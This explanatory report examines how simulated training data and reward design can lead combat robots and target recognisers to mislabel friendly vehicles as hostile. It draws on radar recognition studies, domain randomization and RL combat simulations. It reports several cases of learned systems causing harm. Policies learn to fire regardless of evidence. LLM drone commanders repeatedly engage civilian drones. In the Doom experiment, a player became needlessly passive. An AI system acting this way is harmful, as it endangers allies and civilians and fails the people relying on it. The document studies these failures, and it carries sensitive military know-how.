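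The MSTAR results show that the background is enough to identify most of the vehicles, but they don't prove that a network trained on whole images relies on it, because the vehicle is enough too. Shaya got better evidence by training the networks on sandstone and bare soil and testing them in factory, urban and woodland scenes. With whole images, accuracy was 96.8% on fresh images of the training scenes but 22.8% in the new scenes. Hiding the background in both training and testing raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%. The whole-image network had learned links between ground and vehicle that were false in the new scenes, and these lowered its accuracy.

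Still, the background explains only part of the drop in accuracy, because the network that saw only a square around the vehicle also dropped, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of the remaining drop may come from ground inside that square. The square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fitted in a box of 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of what the network saw was still ground. The vehicle's own radar image can also change, for instance because its shadow is harder to make out in a cluttered scene.

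Previous training on radar images didn't help. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a general-purpose network that others can adapt to their own tasks, and its developers trained it on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR. These scores were 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt's, even though the two networks were about equally accurate on whole images. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8%. It had learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images. Shaya suggests that this taught it a lot about the texture of terrain, but hasn't tested the idea.

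### Vehicles missing from the reference set

The viewing angle can become a shortcut too. A radar's depression angle is how far below the horizontal it points to see the target. ATRNet-STAR has images at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Shaya trained networks on some of these angles and tested them on the others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help.

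In practice, a military reference set will cover some vehicles better than others. To imitate this, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of the other ten at 15° only, then tested it at 60°. Shaya rotated the groups so that each of the 40 types had a turn without 60° training images. Accuracy on the types without those images was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 types had them, so these types did worse because the others were better covered.

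The network assigned 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles to one of the 30 well-covered types, compared with about 75% expected from random guessing. According to Shaya, the network learned to associate the look of a steep view with the types that appeared at that angle in training. The effect was weaker when the gap in angle was smaller. Accuracy on the missing types fell from 41.0% to 28.7% at a gap of 30°, and from 71.0% to 68.6% at 15°.

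An allied vehicle could easily be one of the types with missing images. Suppose an army has radar images of its own vehicles and the enemy's from every angle, but only a few shallow-angle images of a vehicle that a partner country brings to the war. At steep angles, the recogniser will tend to mistake the partner's vehicle for a well-covered type. If 20 of 30 well-covered types are hostile and the mistakes are spread evenly among them, two-thirds of the mistakes will label the vehicle hostile. Real mistakes wouldn't be spread evenly, so an allied vehicle that resembles an enemy one could be labelled hostile much more often. If the partner's vehicle is missing from the training set entirely, the recogniser must name the wrong type unless it can answer "unknown".

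Shaya proposes a simple check. The system normally knows its own viewing angle, so it can calculate how far that is from the closest angle in its reference images of each candidate vehicle. When the gap is large, it passes the case to a human analyst. This wouldn't require a better recogniser, but a robot that has lost its radio link couldn't reach the analyst and would have to hold fire.

### From vehicle types to sides

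Shaya's experiments used real radar images sorted by vehicle type, and the 40 types in ATRNet-STAR are all civilian. None of the images were simulated, and none were labelled "friendly" or "hostile", so the results can't show how often a combat robot would attack its own side.

The mechanism should still carry over, because the training program treats a label as an arbitrary tag and would process "hostile" in the same way as "T-72". Sides may even be easier than vehicle types to link to a background, because a network needs ten distinguishable kinds of ground to name ten types from the ground alone, but only two to name two sides. Scenario designers often create this difference in simulated battles by having one side defend a wood or a village while the other advances along a road. Real enemies may also prefer woodland, which would make the background some evidence of allegiance. But if the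 connection is perfect in the simulator, the recogniser learns to rely on it far more than it should.

The size of the effect may be very different in simulation. The people who collected MSTAR had to take real vehicles to real fields, while a simulator can place any vehicle on any ground with almost no effort. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) trained a recogniser entirely on simulated radar images and randomly varied the background, the sensor noise, the resolution and the position of the vehicle. The recogniser identified 75% of the real MSTAR images correctly. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* later reached almost 88% by using two simulators that work on different principles.

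Both results are well below the usual 99%, but they are better evidence that the recogniser has learned about vehicles, because a recogniser trained without real MSTAR images can't have memorised which field goes with which vehicle. Simulated training can reduce the dependence on background if the developer randomises where vehicles appear, or increase it if the developer always places them according to a battle plan.

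### Cutting out vehicles and swapping backgrounds

One remedy is to remove the background before training. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing cut out the vehicles in MSTAR and reached 97.2% accuracy with the vehicle alone, according to Shaya. But the robot must then cut out every vehicle it meets in the field, and a badly drawn outline can remove part of the vehicle. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists this loss of detail and the method's complexity as drawbacks. Cutting out a vehicle can also remove its radar shadow, which alone gave 77.0% accuracy in Heiligers and Huizing's study.

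Another remedy is to keep whole images but put each vehicle on many different backgrounds during training, so the background no longer predicts the label. Geng and colleagues did this with pieces of terrain that the MSTAR radar had recorded separately, including roads, trees, streams and car parks. They used different pieces for training and testing. Networks trained on the original images identified only 50% to 60% of test vehicles correctly when the backgrounds were new. After training on swapped backgrounds, all the networks scored above 90%. With two new backgrounds for each training image, they did about as well as they originally had on unaltered images.

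Roder and Schweighofer automated the process for ordinary pictures. A person marks roughly where the object is in a few hundred images. For Waterbirds, this took 287 images and a little over four hours. A small network learns from these marks to separate object from background in the rest of the collection. Another program fills in the background where each object was removed, and the training program pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

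On Waterbirds without the 240 exceptions, this method raised accuracy on the worst combination from 33.4% to 92.2%. On the generated pictures of cars and trucks, where it got its few hundred marked examples from another program, it raised accuracy on the worst combination from 9.5% to 87.2%. Some other remedies give more weight to exceptions already in the data, so they fail when there are none. One of them, Deep Feature Reweighting, scored 90.7% on the worst Waterbirds combination with the exceptions and 15.1% without them. A developer whose simulator never puts a friend in woodland also has no exceptions to reweight.

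Background swapping can't remove a shortcut that is part of the vehicle. If all the friendly tanks in the simulator are clean and all the hostile ones are muddy, the mud moves with the tank to every new background. Swapping also doesn't stop a recogniser from treating vehicle type as a sign of allegiance when the two sides have different tanks. Roder and Schweighofer also warn that unrealistic composite pictures could cause new failures, and that people may wrongly assume a recogniser that copes with new backgrounds will cope with other changes too. The developer of the road-and-woodland simulator could randomise the starting positions in an afternoon, but would have to suspect that the recogniser was using the mud as a cue before randomising that too.

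## What does a simulated battlefield leave out?

Suppose the developer removes both shortcuts by putting friendly and hostile vehicles in the simulator on the same ground, with the same mud on them. The recogniser then has to tell them apart by the vehicles themselves, but these are simulated vehicles, seen through a simulated camera in a scripted war. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses "simulation-to-reality gap" for any difference between a simulated object, behaviour or observation and its real counterpart, not only for the loss of performance. Some of these differences only lower accuracy, but others could make the recogniser mistake a friend for an enemy.

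### Blur, heat and smoke

A Leopard 2 has seven road wheels on each side and a T-90 has six. In a sharp simulated image, a recogniser can tell the two tanks apart by their wheels. A real camera on a moving robot at dusk produces grainy, blurred images in which the wheels can merge into one dark band. The recogniser then has only the rough outline of a tank with a long gun, and may label the Leopard hostile. Synthetic images also tend to vary less in fine texture than real ones, as Hofmeijer and colleagues report, so a recogniser may never have been trained on the kind of detail a real sensor captures.

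Thermal images are harder to simulate, because the program must calculate how warm each part of the vehicle is. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) lists three ways in which simulated thermal images differ from real ones: how heat spreads and fades, how the camera compresses a wide range of temperatures into a limited range of greys, and the sensor's noise. In 1991, hot wheels seen through a thermal sight saved a group of American scouts from their own side's tanks. If every friendly vehicle in a simulator has just been driving, a recogniser can learn to depend on hot wheels, and then label a friendly vehicle hostile because its wheels are cold after a night parked.

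Smoke, fog and dust hide parts of a vehicle. If smoke covers a friendly tank's turret and its identification panel, the visible hull may look much like an enemy's. A simulator that draws smoke as an even grey layer doesn't train the recogniser on partly hidden vehicles. Pasting simulated objects into real scenes causes a different problem. *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge* (2026) describes it for infrared images of the sea. The wind that roughened the water in the real picture would also have changed the shape and warmth of the wake, but the pasted wake stays the same. Background swapping on land has the same weakness, since a tank cut out of a picture of a dry field still looks dry when it is pasted into a rainy one.

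### Vehicles, people and radio links

Simulated tanks are often intact and in standard configuration. Real ones lose side skirts to shellfire, carry extra fuel drums, and in Ukraine often have improvised metal cages to stop drones. If only enemy tanks had cages when the developer collected reference pictures, a friendly crew that later welds one on will make its own tank look more like an enemy to the robot.

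Mud can also make a friendly vehicle look like an enemy by hiding its marking. Suppose all 100 friendly vehicles in a simulator have a clean identification panel and none of the 100 enemy vehicles has one, so any vehicle without a visible panel is an enemy. In the field, mud hides the panels of 20 friendly vehicles. Now 120 vehicles have no visible panel, and one in six of them is friendly. A recogniser trained in this simulator still treats a missing panel as near-certain proof of an enemy.

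A simulated battle may also include only the two armies. If the only pickup trucks in it carry enemy gunners, the recogniser may label a farmer's or a friendly medical team's pickup hostile. Even software that can sort vehicles may misidentify people on foot. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that supposedly distinguished military vehicles from civilian ones, but it marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

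Some simulators give the robot a perfect radio link, with a fresh report of every friendly position each second. A policy can then learn to treat a vehicle as hostile if no friend has reported from that spot. Under jamming, the latest report may be ten minutes old. A friendly truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in that time, so it can appear where the robot's map shows no friends.

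Changes in enemy tactics can also change how friendly forces behave. Suppose friendly trucks in the simulator travel in long columns and enemy trucks travel alone at high speed. When the real enemy starts hunting columns with drones, friendly drivers spread out and speed up. They now match the pattern the robot learned for enemy trucks, even though enemy trucks still drive as they did before.

### Accuracy in bad conditions

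The US military's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and radar data to find and rank targets, had great difficulty with poor visibility. Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put its accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure object recognition, not the ability to tell friend from foe, and it is unclear from them whether simulated training played any part. They are also out of date. The Pentagon has since made Maven an official programme and added a language model to it, and image recognition in general has improved.

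An experimental US Air Force targeting system did even worse in 2021. In real conditions, it was correct about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

### Why low error in the simulator guarantees little

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule learned in one setting can do in another. It applies to rules that choose between two labels, such as "friendly" and "hostile". Leaving out an allowance for the limited number of sample images, it is

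$$\varepsilon_{\text{field}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{sim}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is the rule the recogniser has learned. Its simulator error, $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$, is the share of simulated objects it labels wrongly, and its field error, $\varepsilon_{\text{field}}$, is the share of real objects it labels wrongly.

The divergence, $d$, measures how far the two sets of images differ in ways that matter to rules of this kind. For example, the recogniser could have learned a rule based on road wheels or one based on identification panels. The two rules always agree on clean simulated vehicles, but they disagree on 30% of vehicles in the field, where mud hides many panels. Their rate of disagreement is therefore 30 percentage points higher in the field than in simulation. Half of $d$ is the largest such difference, in either direction, for any pair of possible rules,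 so here half of $d$ is at least 30%.

A developer can estimate the divergence from field images without knowing which vehicles in them are friendly. The usual method is to train a second program to tell simulated images from real ones. The better this program does, the larger the divergence. If it makes no mistakes, half of $d$ can reach its maximum of 100%, and the limit then provides no guarantee.

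The joint error, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of simulator error and field error that any single rule can achieve. Suppose T-72s make up 20% of vehicles in both settings, but they are all hostile in the simulator and all captured tanks with friendly crews in the field. If the images are identical, an image-only rule must get the T-72s wrong in one setting or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 20% even though $d$ may be zero. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that matching the two sets of images may not be enough. To measure $\lambda$, the developer would need reliably labeled field images, and the lack of these is a main reason for using a simulator.

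If the simulator error is 1%, half the divergence is 30% and the joint error is 4%, the field error is at most 35%. It might be only 2%. Improving the simulator score from 99% to 99.9% lowers the upper limit by less than one percentage point. The formula also counts missing an enemy the same as labelling a friend hostile, so all the errors it allows could be of the second kind.

### Training on simulated radar images and testing on real ones

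Radar researchers have measured the gap directly. For *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, a team from the French company Scalian and the French defence ministry trained recognisers only on simulated images of the ten MSTAR vehicle types, then tested them on the real MSTAR images. The team used two simulators and gave both the same 3D models from the internet and the same surface materials. MOCEM searches a 3D model for shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates each echo from a formula. Salsa traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle.

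Recognisers trained on MOCEM images identified 80.58% of the real vehicles correctly, and those trained on Salsa images 86.35%. Training on both raised this to 87.91%. The choice of simulator made a difference of almost six percentage points, although the team found it hard to tell either simulator's images from real ones by eye. A commander can therefore tell little about how a recogniser will perform from how convincing its simulated training images look.

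Even the recognisers trained on both sets misclassified 20.4% of the real T-72 images as the older T-62. The team considers the error understandable because the tanks are similar in shape and size. Accuracy rises to 92.14% if both count as "main battle tank". But if an army with T-72s fought an enemy with T-62s, that error rate would mean labelling about one in five images of its own tanks as hostile.

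In a later study, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, looked at one physical effect that a simulator might leave out. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, so the ground changes the vehicle's own echo. The team produced the same 21,600 simulated images with different kinds of ground and again tested on real MSTAR images:

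| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No echoes between vehicle and ground | 77.93% |
| Perfectly flat ground | 79.43% |
| One type of rough ground (nine types, trained separately) | 82.34% to 86.42% |
| All nine types of rough ground mixed | about 87% |

Leaving out these echoes lowered the score by more than eight points compared with the best single type of ground. The developers couldn't have made up the difference with more images, since Salsa produces all 21,600 in only about seven minutes on one graphics card.

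Camus and colleagues also tested the recognisers trained on mixed ground with new simulated images, distorted to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. Accuracy still averaged 93.59%, an error rate of 6.4%, compared with about 13% on real images. Even a simulated test made harder on purpose therefore underestimated the real error rate by about half.

Accuracy can be much higher when the simulated vehicles closely match the real ones. One group got almost 95% on SAMPLE, the paired collection of real and simulated radar images, whose creators used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to simulate them. Accuracy with the same approach dropped to 66% under slightly less favourable conditions. An army can measure its own vehicles in this much detail, but usually not the enemy's.

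### Simulated photographs and drones

The military vehicle detector's low score after training on 3D renderings alone showed that simulated images also help much less on their own in ordinary photography. Fokkinga and colleagues had adapted the image generator with 360 real photographs, 24 of each vehicle type. The same detector scored 57.7 out of 100 when they trained it only on 2,250 pictures from that generator, and 83.1 when they trained it directly on the real photographs.

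The synthetic images helped when added to real photographs. With only eight real photographs per type, the detector scored 82.7 when Fokkinga and colleagues added the 3D renderings and generated images that followed the outlines of the 3D models. This nearly matched the 83.1 it scored with 24 real photographs per type and no synthetic images. Making the same additions to the 24 photographs raised the score to 89.3.

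The image generator often showed an armoured vehicle in plain view when the instructions called for one partly hidden behind boulders, and it tended to produce views from the front or slightly to one side. Most of the test photographs were also close-ups, so these scores probably overstate performance on small, distant, half-hidden vehicles.

Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2025), in *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection*, trained a detector to find drones in front of buildings and trees. It combines an ordinary recognition network with one designed to find camouflaged animals. They first trained it on 10,446 fairly simple synthetic images modelled on the place where they had filmed their real test footage, then on 131,238 more varied synthetic images and 5,200 real ones from a public collection. On test scenes with many trees, the share of drones the detector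 missed fell from 33.5% to 13.9%. The second training set added both variety and real images, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. At the image size used for this comparison, false alarms in front of buildings rose from 6.6% to 16.6% of all detections, although they fell at a smaller size. For a weapon, more false alarms could matter more than fewer missed drones.

*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports a similar result for the driving simulator CARLA, which can imitate an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Detectors trained only on simulated event-camera data did poorly on real recordings, but improved markedly with even small amounts of real data.

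Hofmeijer and colleagues note in their review that it is still unclear why a few real images help so much. Real images may correct the network's reliance on shortcuts that exist only in synthetic ones. They may also change how the network combines simple features, such as edges, without forcing it to relearn them. The second explanation fits evidence that networks trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later stages. Either way, the real images must be of the right kind, because a few photographs of clean tanks on a training ground won't teach a recogniser what the same tanks look like after a month of fighting.

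### Domain randomization

Developers can also make the simulator extremely varied instead of realistic. In domain randomization, they vary textures, lighting, camera positions and other settings, hoping that reality will look like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation*, trained a detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot arm to pick them out of clutter. Others have since used the method to train robot hands and walking robots in simulation, according to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025).

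How well a simulation-trained robot works in the real world depends heavily on what the developer varies in training. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 trials with real two-armed robots that had trained only in simulation. Varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying background textures or lighting. More realistic graphics and physics also helped, but with diminishing returns. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which variety was more useful than realism. If this carries over to combat robots, developers should vary distance and viewing angle before they spend money on more realistic graphics.

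The method rests on an assumption, which Jin and colleagues write as

$$\text{supp}(p_{\text{real}}) \subseteq \text{supp}(p_{\text{DR}})$$

The randomized simulator must be able to produce every observation that can occur in reality. No one can check that for a war that hasn't started. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) notes that developers generally don't know beforehand which settings will work best, and adjust them after seeing how the robot does in the real world. A factory can tolerate a few dropped parts while its engineers do this, but an army would be adjusting the settings after its robots had fired at people.

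Randomization also covers only what someone thought to vary. Some programs widen the ranges automatically during training, but only for the settings the developer selected, according to *Physical AI* (2026). *World Models* (2026) adds that all the variation happens within a fixed physics engine, whose assumptions may be wrong. In the radar experiments, for example, Camus and colleagues randomly varied four settings, including background clutter and sensor noise, but this didn't make up for the missing echoes between vehicle and ground.

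Randomising everything is also unsafe. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations can teach a robot to ignore the wrong things, and that very wide variation can make it overcautious and less precise. Suppose a developer covers all simulated vehicles in random colours and symbols so that the recogniser won't depend on paint. The recogniser may then learn to ignore all markings, including the panel that identifies a friend.

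### An enemy who tries to deceive

An enemy can study a robot's mistakes and try to cause more of them, while weather and mud don't respond to what the robot does. Popular Science quotes a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research that calls conflict environments "harsh, dynamic and adversarial" and always more variable than the data developers train on. One of its examples is a robot scout that reads its location from a nearby phone mast while an opponent feeds it false information.

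Deception can cause friendly fire in several ways. A decoy draws fire to a place the enemy has chosen, which may be close to a friendly patrol. False navigation signals can make a friendly vehicle report a position two kilometres from its real one, so that the robot detects a vehicle where no friendly one is reported. Once soldiers know that the enemy is copying their identification panels, they may set the robot to ignore panels, and friendly crews then lose a means of showing which side they are on.

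Camouflage makes vehicles of both sides harder to identify. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of 303 real photographs of seven military vehicle types, including the Leopard 2 and the T-90, under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which works against more than one kind of sensor. Telling similar vehicles apart in these pictures is harder than finding them, because the camouflage covers the details that distinguish them. A recogniser trained in a simulator where every T-90 is hostile could therefore mistake a Leopard 2 under a net for a T-90 and label it an enemy. Suitable pictures are rare even for testing, and the set has only 69 images of multi-spectral camouflage, covering four vehicle types.

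Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

Fake images are another means of deception. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, points out that armies can now produce them in very large quantities. Developers who collect reference photographs from the web, as Fokkinga and colleagues did, could end up training on some of these fakes.

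A scripted enemy in a simulator doesn't prepare a robot for any of this. The developer writes the script before training begins, so the enemy can't adapt to what the robot learns. If the robot never fires at vehicles with a certain panel, the enemy won't start copying the panel, and even after a million battles the robot will not have lost a point by relying on it. The developer can replace the script with an opponent that also learns by trial and error, and that opponent may well discover some tricks. But it can use only the moves that the simulator allows. If the simulator has no paint, captured vehicles or false radio messages, the robot gets no practice against them.

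## How do target mix and rewards in training affect the decision to fire?

A simulator can contain the wrong proportion of friends and enemies even if every simulated vehicle looks exactly like the real one. The share of encountered objects that are hostile, called the base rate, affects how often a "hostile" label is correct. The rewards used in training determine how sure the robot must be before it fires. The evidence in this section comes from arithmetic with invented numbers, experiments in simulated battles and one study of soldiers, not from fielded weapons.

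### Equal accuracy, unequal danger

Suppose a recogniser flags 95% of enemies and 5% of friends as hostile. In the simulator, 80% of contacts are hostile and the rest are friendly. Out of 1,000 contacts, the recogniser flags 760 of the 800 enemies and 10 of the 200 friends, so 98.7% of its flags are correct.

The army then sends the robot to guard a supply road in a rear area, where only 5% of contacts are hostile. Out of 1,000 contacts, 50 are enemies and 950 are friends. On average, the recogniser flags 47.5 enemies and 47.5 friends, so only half of its flags are now correct.

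A robot that fires on every contact the recogniser flags as an enemy would fire on 10 friends per 1,000 contacts in the simulator and almost 48 on the supply road, even though the recogniser is 95% accurate and the vehicles look the same in both places.

Simulated battles tend to be full of enemies because a policy learns from rewards, and a day of watching friendly trucks go by produces hardly any. Medical software has a similar problem. Developers often deliberately train it on a more even mix of patients with and without a disease than doctors see in practice (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*).

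### Correcting for a new mix

If the robot knows both base rates, it can correct its estimate. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged contact is hostile and $\pi$ the base rate. Then

$$\frac{p_{\text{field}}}{1-p_{\text{field}}} = \frac{p_{\text{sim}}}{1-p_{\text{sim}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{field}}/(1-\pi_{\text{field}})}{\pi_{\text{sim}}/(1-\pi_{\text{sim}})}$$

In the simulator, the odds that a flag is right are 760 to 10, or 76 to 1. The base-rate odds are 4 to 1 in the simulator and 1 to 19 on the supply road, and dividing the road's odds by the simulator's gives 1/76. Multiplying 76 by 1/76 gives odds of 1 to 1 on the road, or a 50% chance that a flag is right, which matches the result found by counting.

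Flores and colleagues use an equivalent formula, which is valid only if each class looks the same in training and in deployment. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) calls it label shift when class proportions change but the appearance of each class doesn't. For a robot, friendly trucks on the supply road would have to look like those in the simulator.

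The robot also needs the new base rate, which it can estimate from the share of contacts it flags. With the error rates above, flagging 9.5% of contacts implies that 5% are hostile. Now suppose mud makes friendly trucks harder to recognise, and the recogniser flags 10% of them instead of 5%. The share of contacts flagged rises to 14.25%, though still only 5% are hostile. The robot, still using the old error rate, estimates that about 10% of contacts are hostile and that a flag is right 69% of the time, when it is actually right only 33% of the time.

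*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a more refined way to estimate the new proportions, but it also assumes that the classifier is fairly accurate and that its stated probabilities can be trusted. A commander could instead enter a base rate by hand. Even a rough figure would help, because a hostile flag on the supply road would be right only 16% of the time if 1% of contacts were hostile, but 83% of the time if 20% were.

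### How sure the robot should be

Suppose hitting an enemy earns $G$ points, hitting a friend costs $C$ points, and holding fire earns nothing. If the probability that the contact is hostile is $p$, firing earns $pG - (1-p)C$ on average. This is greater than zero only if

$$p > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of $C$ to $G$. The last column of the table shows the result of applying this threshold to the recogniser above, which flags enemies at 19 times the rate it flags friends.

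| Cost of hitting a friend ÷ gain from hitting an enemy | Fire only above this probability | Share of contacts that must be hostile before one flag justifies firing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | more than 5% |
| 10 | 0.91 | more than 34% |
| 100 | 0.99 | more than 84% |

If the penalty for shooting a friend is 10 times the reward for shooting an enemy, firing on every contact flagged as hostile is the right choice in the simulator, where 80% of contacts are hostile, but the wrong one on the supply road. With a reward of 10 points and a penalty of 100, the robot gains 6,600 points per 1,000 contacts in the simulator and loses 4,275 on the road.

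A robot trained by reinforcement learning may never calculate a probability or a threshold. It simply learns that firing on flags earned points, and it will go on firing after the base rate changes unless its training included different base rates and some way to tell which one applied. (A policy can also learn a different goal altogether, which is a separate problem.)

### How rewards lower the threshold

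Real reward schemes usually include more than hits. Let $L$ be the average loss from leaving an enemy alone, for instance because it may destroy the robot, and let $w$ be the penalty for the time lost by waiting. Firing now pays if

$$p > \frac{C-w}{C+G+L}$$

With $G = 10$ and $C = 100$, the threshold is 0.91. If losing the robot carries a 100-point penalty and an enemy left alone destroys it half the time, then $L = 50$ and the threshold falls to 0.63. If holding fire also means waiting ten minutes, at a penalty of one point per minute, the threshold falls to 0.56. The penalty for hitting a friend hasn't changed, but the robot will now fire even when there is a 44% chance of hitting one.

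Training with very few friends can remove almost all of that penalty's effect. If 999 out of 1,000 simulated contacts are hostile, even a contact the recogniser doesn't flag is 98% likely to be an enemy. With the 10-point gain and 100-point penalty but without the extra terms, a policy that fires only on flagged contacts scores about 9,485 points, while one that fires on every contact scores 9,890. Training would therefore favour firing regardless of the recogniser's output.

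Small, frequent rewards can also weaken the effect of a rare penalty. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated aircraft to escape from opponents. In one version, an aircraft lost 2 points if an opponent destroyed it, but earned 0.1 points for every step it spent far from opponents, up to 30 points over a full 300-step battle. It escaped less successfully than an aircraft trained with penalties alone. Selmonaj and colleagues explain that the total could stay positive even when the aircraft was destroyed, so the penalty had less effect on learning. A penalty for hitting a friend could be weakened in a similar way.

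### Friendly-fire penalties in published simulations

The same air-combat study is unusual in reporting its penalty for friendly fire. An aircraft in fighting mode earns between 1 and 2 points for destroying an opponent, depending on its position and remaining ammunition. It loses 2 points for destroying a friend, 2 for being destroyed itself, and 5 for flying off the map. Counting only the points for destroying opponents and friends, the probability that the target is an enemy must exceed a threshold between 0.50 and 0.67 for a hit to gain points on average.

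Selmonaj and colleagues penalised flying off the map more heavily than killing a friend because they expected flying off the map to be rarer but still wanted it to influence training. They chose the penalties to shape behaviour, not to rank the acts morally, but the penalties still determine what the policy learns.

Selmonaj and colleagues also tried to make the aircraft more cautious with a harsher penalty, in which the friendly aircraft that was hit lost 2 points too. Friendly fire became less frequent, but more battles ended in a draw. They kept the milder penalty, concluding that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. A separate "commander" policy, which chooses whether each aircraft fights or flees and which opponent it attacks, has no penalty for friendly kills.

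These losses came from shooting when a friend was in the way. None came from mistaking a friend for an enemy, because the aircraft in this simulation have perfect information. Uncertainty about which aircraft are friendly would add to the losses.

A later air-combat simulation by some of the same researchers has no penalty for hitting a friend. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) give the attack policy 1 to 10 points for destroying an enemy, and subtract 5 if the aircraft crashes or is shot down and 0.1 for each shot it fires. They trained the policy in one-against-one duels, where a friendly-fire penalty would have had no effect because there were no teammates to hit. The policy receives information only about its own aircraft and the nearest enemy, because the researchers thought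 that more might interfere with precise flying. They then used it in battles of up to ten against ten. The team won 83% of the largest battles, but the results don't report friendly kills.

Other recent simulations follow the same pattern. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025) describes a reward of 200 points for shooting down an enemy and a penalty of 200 for being shot down, but lists no reward or penalty for shooting down a friend. *BVR Sim* (2026) includes a penalty for launching duplicate missiles but names none for friendly fire. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) uses a shared team reward that falls whenever the team loses an aircraft. If a friend could shoot that aircraft down, the team would lose only as many points as if an enemy had done it.

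Leaving out friendly fire is reasonable in research on manoeuvring, especially if the simulator doesn't allow a missile to hit a friend. It becomes dangerous if someone reuses the policy, or copies its reward scheme, for a weapon that can hit friends.

Scoring can also omit a penalty for engaging civilians. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026) had language models command four simulated drones defending an area. Each contact had a 70% chance of being a hostile drone, 15% of being a bird and 15% of being a civilian drone. The defenders earned 1 or 2 points for stopping a hostile drone and lost the game at once if one got through. They lost no points for engaging a civilian drone, although the instructions warned that doing so would waste a defender's time.

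One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sent a defender after a civilian drone 134 times in 80 games. The three models together went after a bird at most once in 240 games, so they weren't attacking everything. They had trouble with civilian drones that looked like hostile ones, and the scoring gave them little reason to hold back when unsure. They were small models from 2025, given written rules and no training on the game, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have produced.

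### A robot that won't fire

A very high penalty for hitting friends can make a robot useless. If the penalty for hitting a friend is 100 times the reward for hitting an enemy, a single flag no longer justifies firing, even in the simulator. The best policy is then never to fire, which lets all 800 enemies per 1,000 contacts get past. If the robot is guarding a field hospital, patients could die as a result.

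Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, tested this trade-off in a version of the video game Doom. The player stands still with a rocket launcher, earns a point for each enemy killed, and is supposed to spare neutral creatures. Level 1 has four enemies and four neutrals on the field at a time, and level 3 has two enemies and six neutrals. Creatures that die are replaced immediately. The table gives average kills per game, which normally lasts 60 seconds:

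| Training method | Level 1: enemies | Level 1: neutrals | Level 3: enemies | Level 3: neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral deaths ignored | 78.6 | 41.1 | 34.9 | 84.4 |
| One point lost per neutral death | 68.7 | 24.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Limit on average neutral deaths | 43.3 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 5.0 |

The same one-point penalty produced a reckless player on level 1 and a nearly passive one on level 3. Besides a different mix of targets, level 3 had faster, more distant enemies and more fragile neutrals. Many of the neutrals' deaths probably had nothing to do with mistaken identity, because enemies and neutrals look different and a rocket's blast can kill a neutral standing beside an enemy.

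On level 3, the passive player was too cautious even by its own scoring. Its kills were worth an average of 2.6 points after the penalty, while those of the player trained with a limit would have been worth 9.5 under the same scoring. Training had led the passive player to hold fire although a better policy existed.

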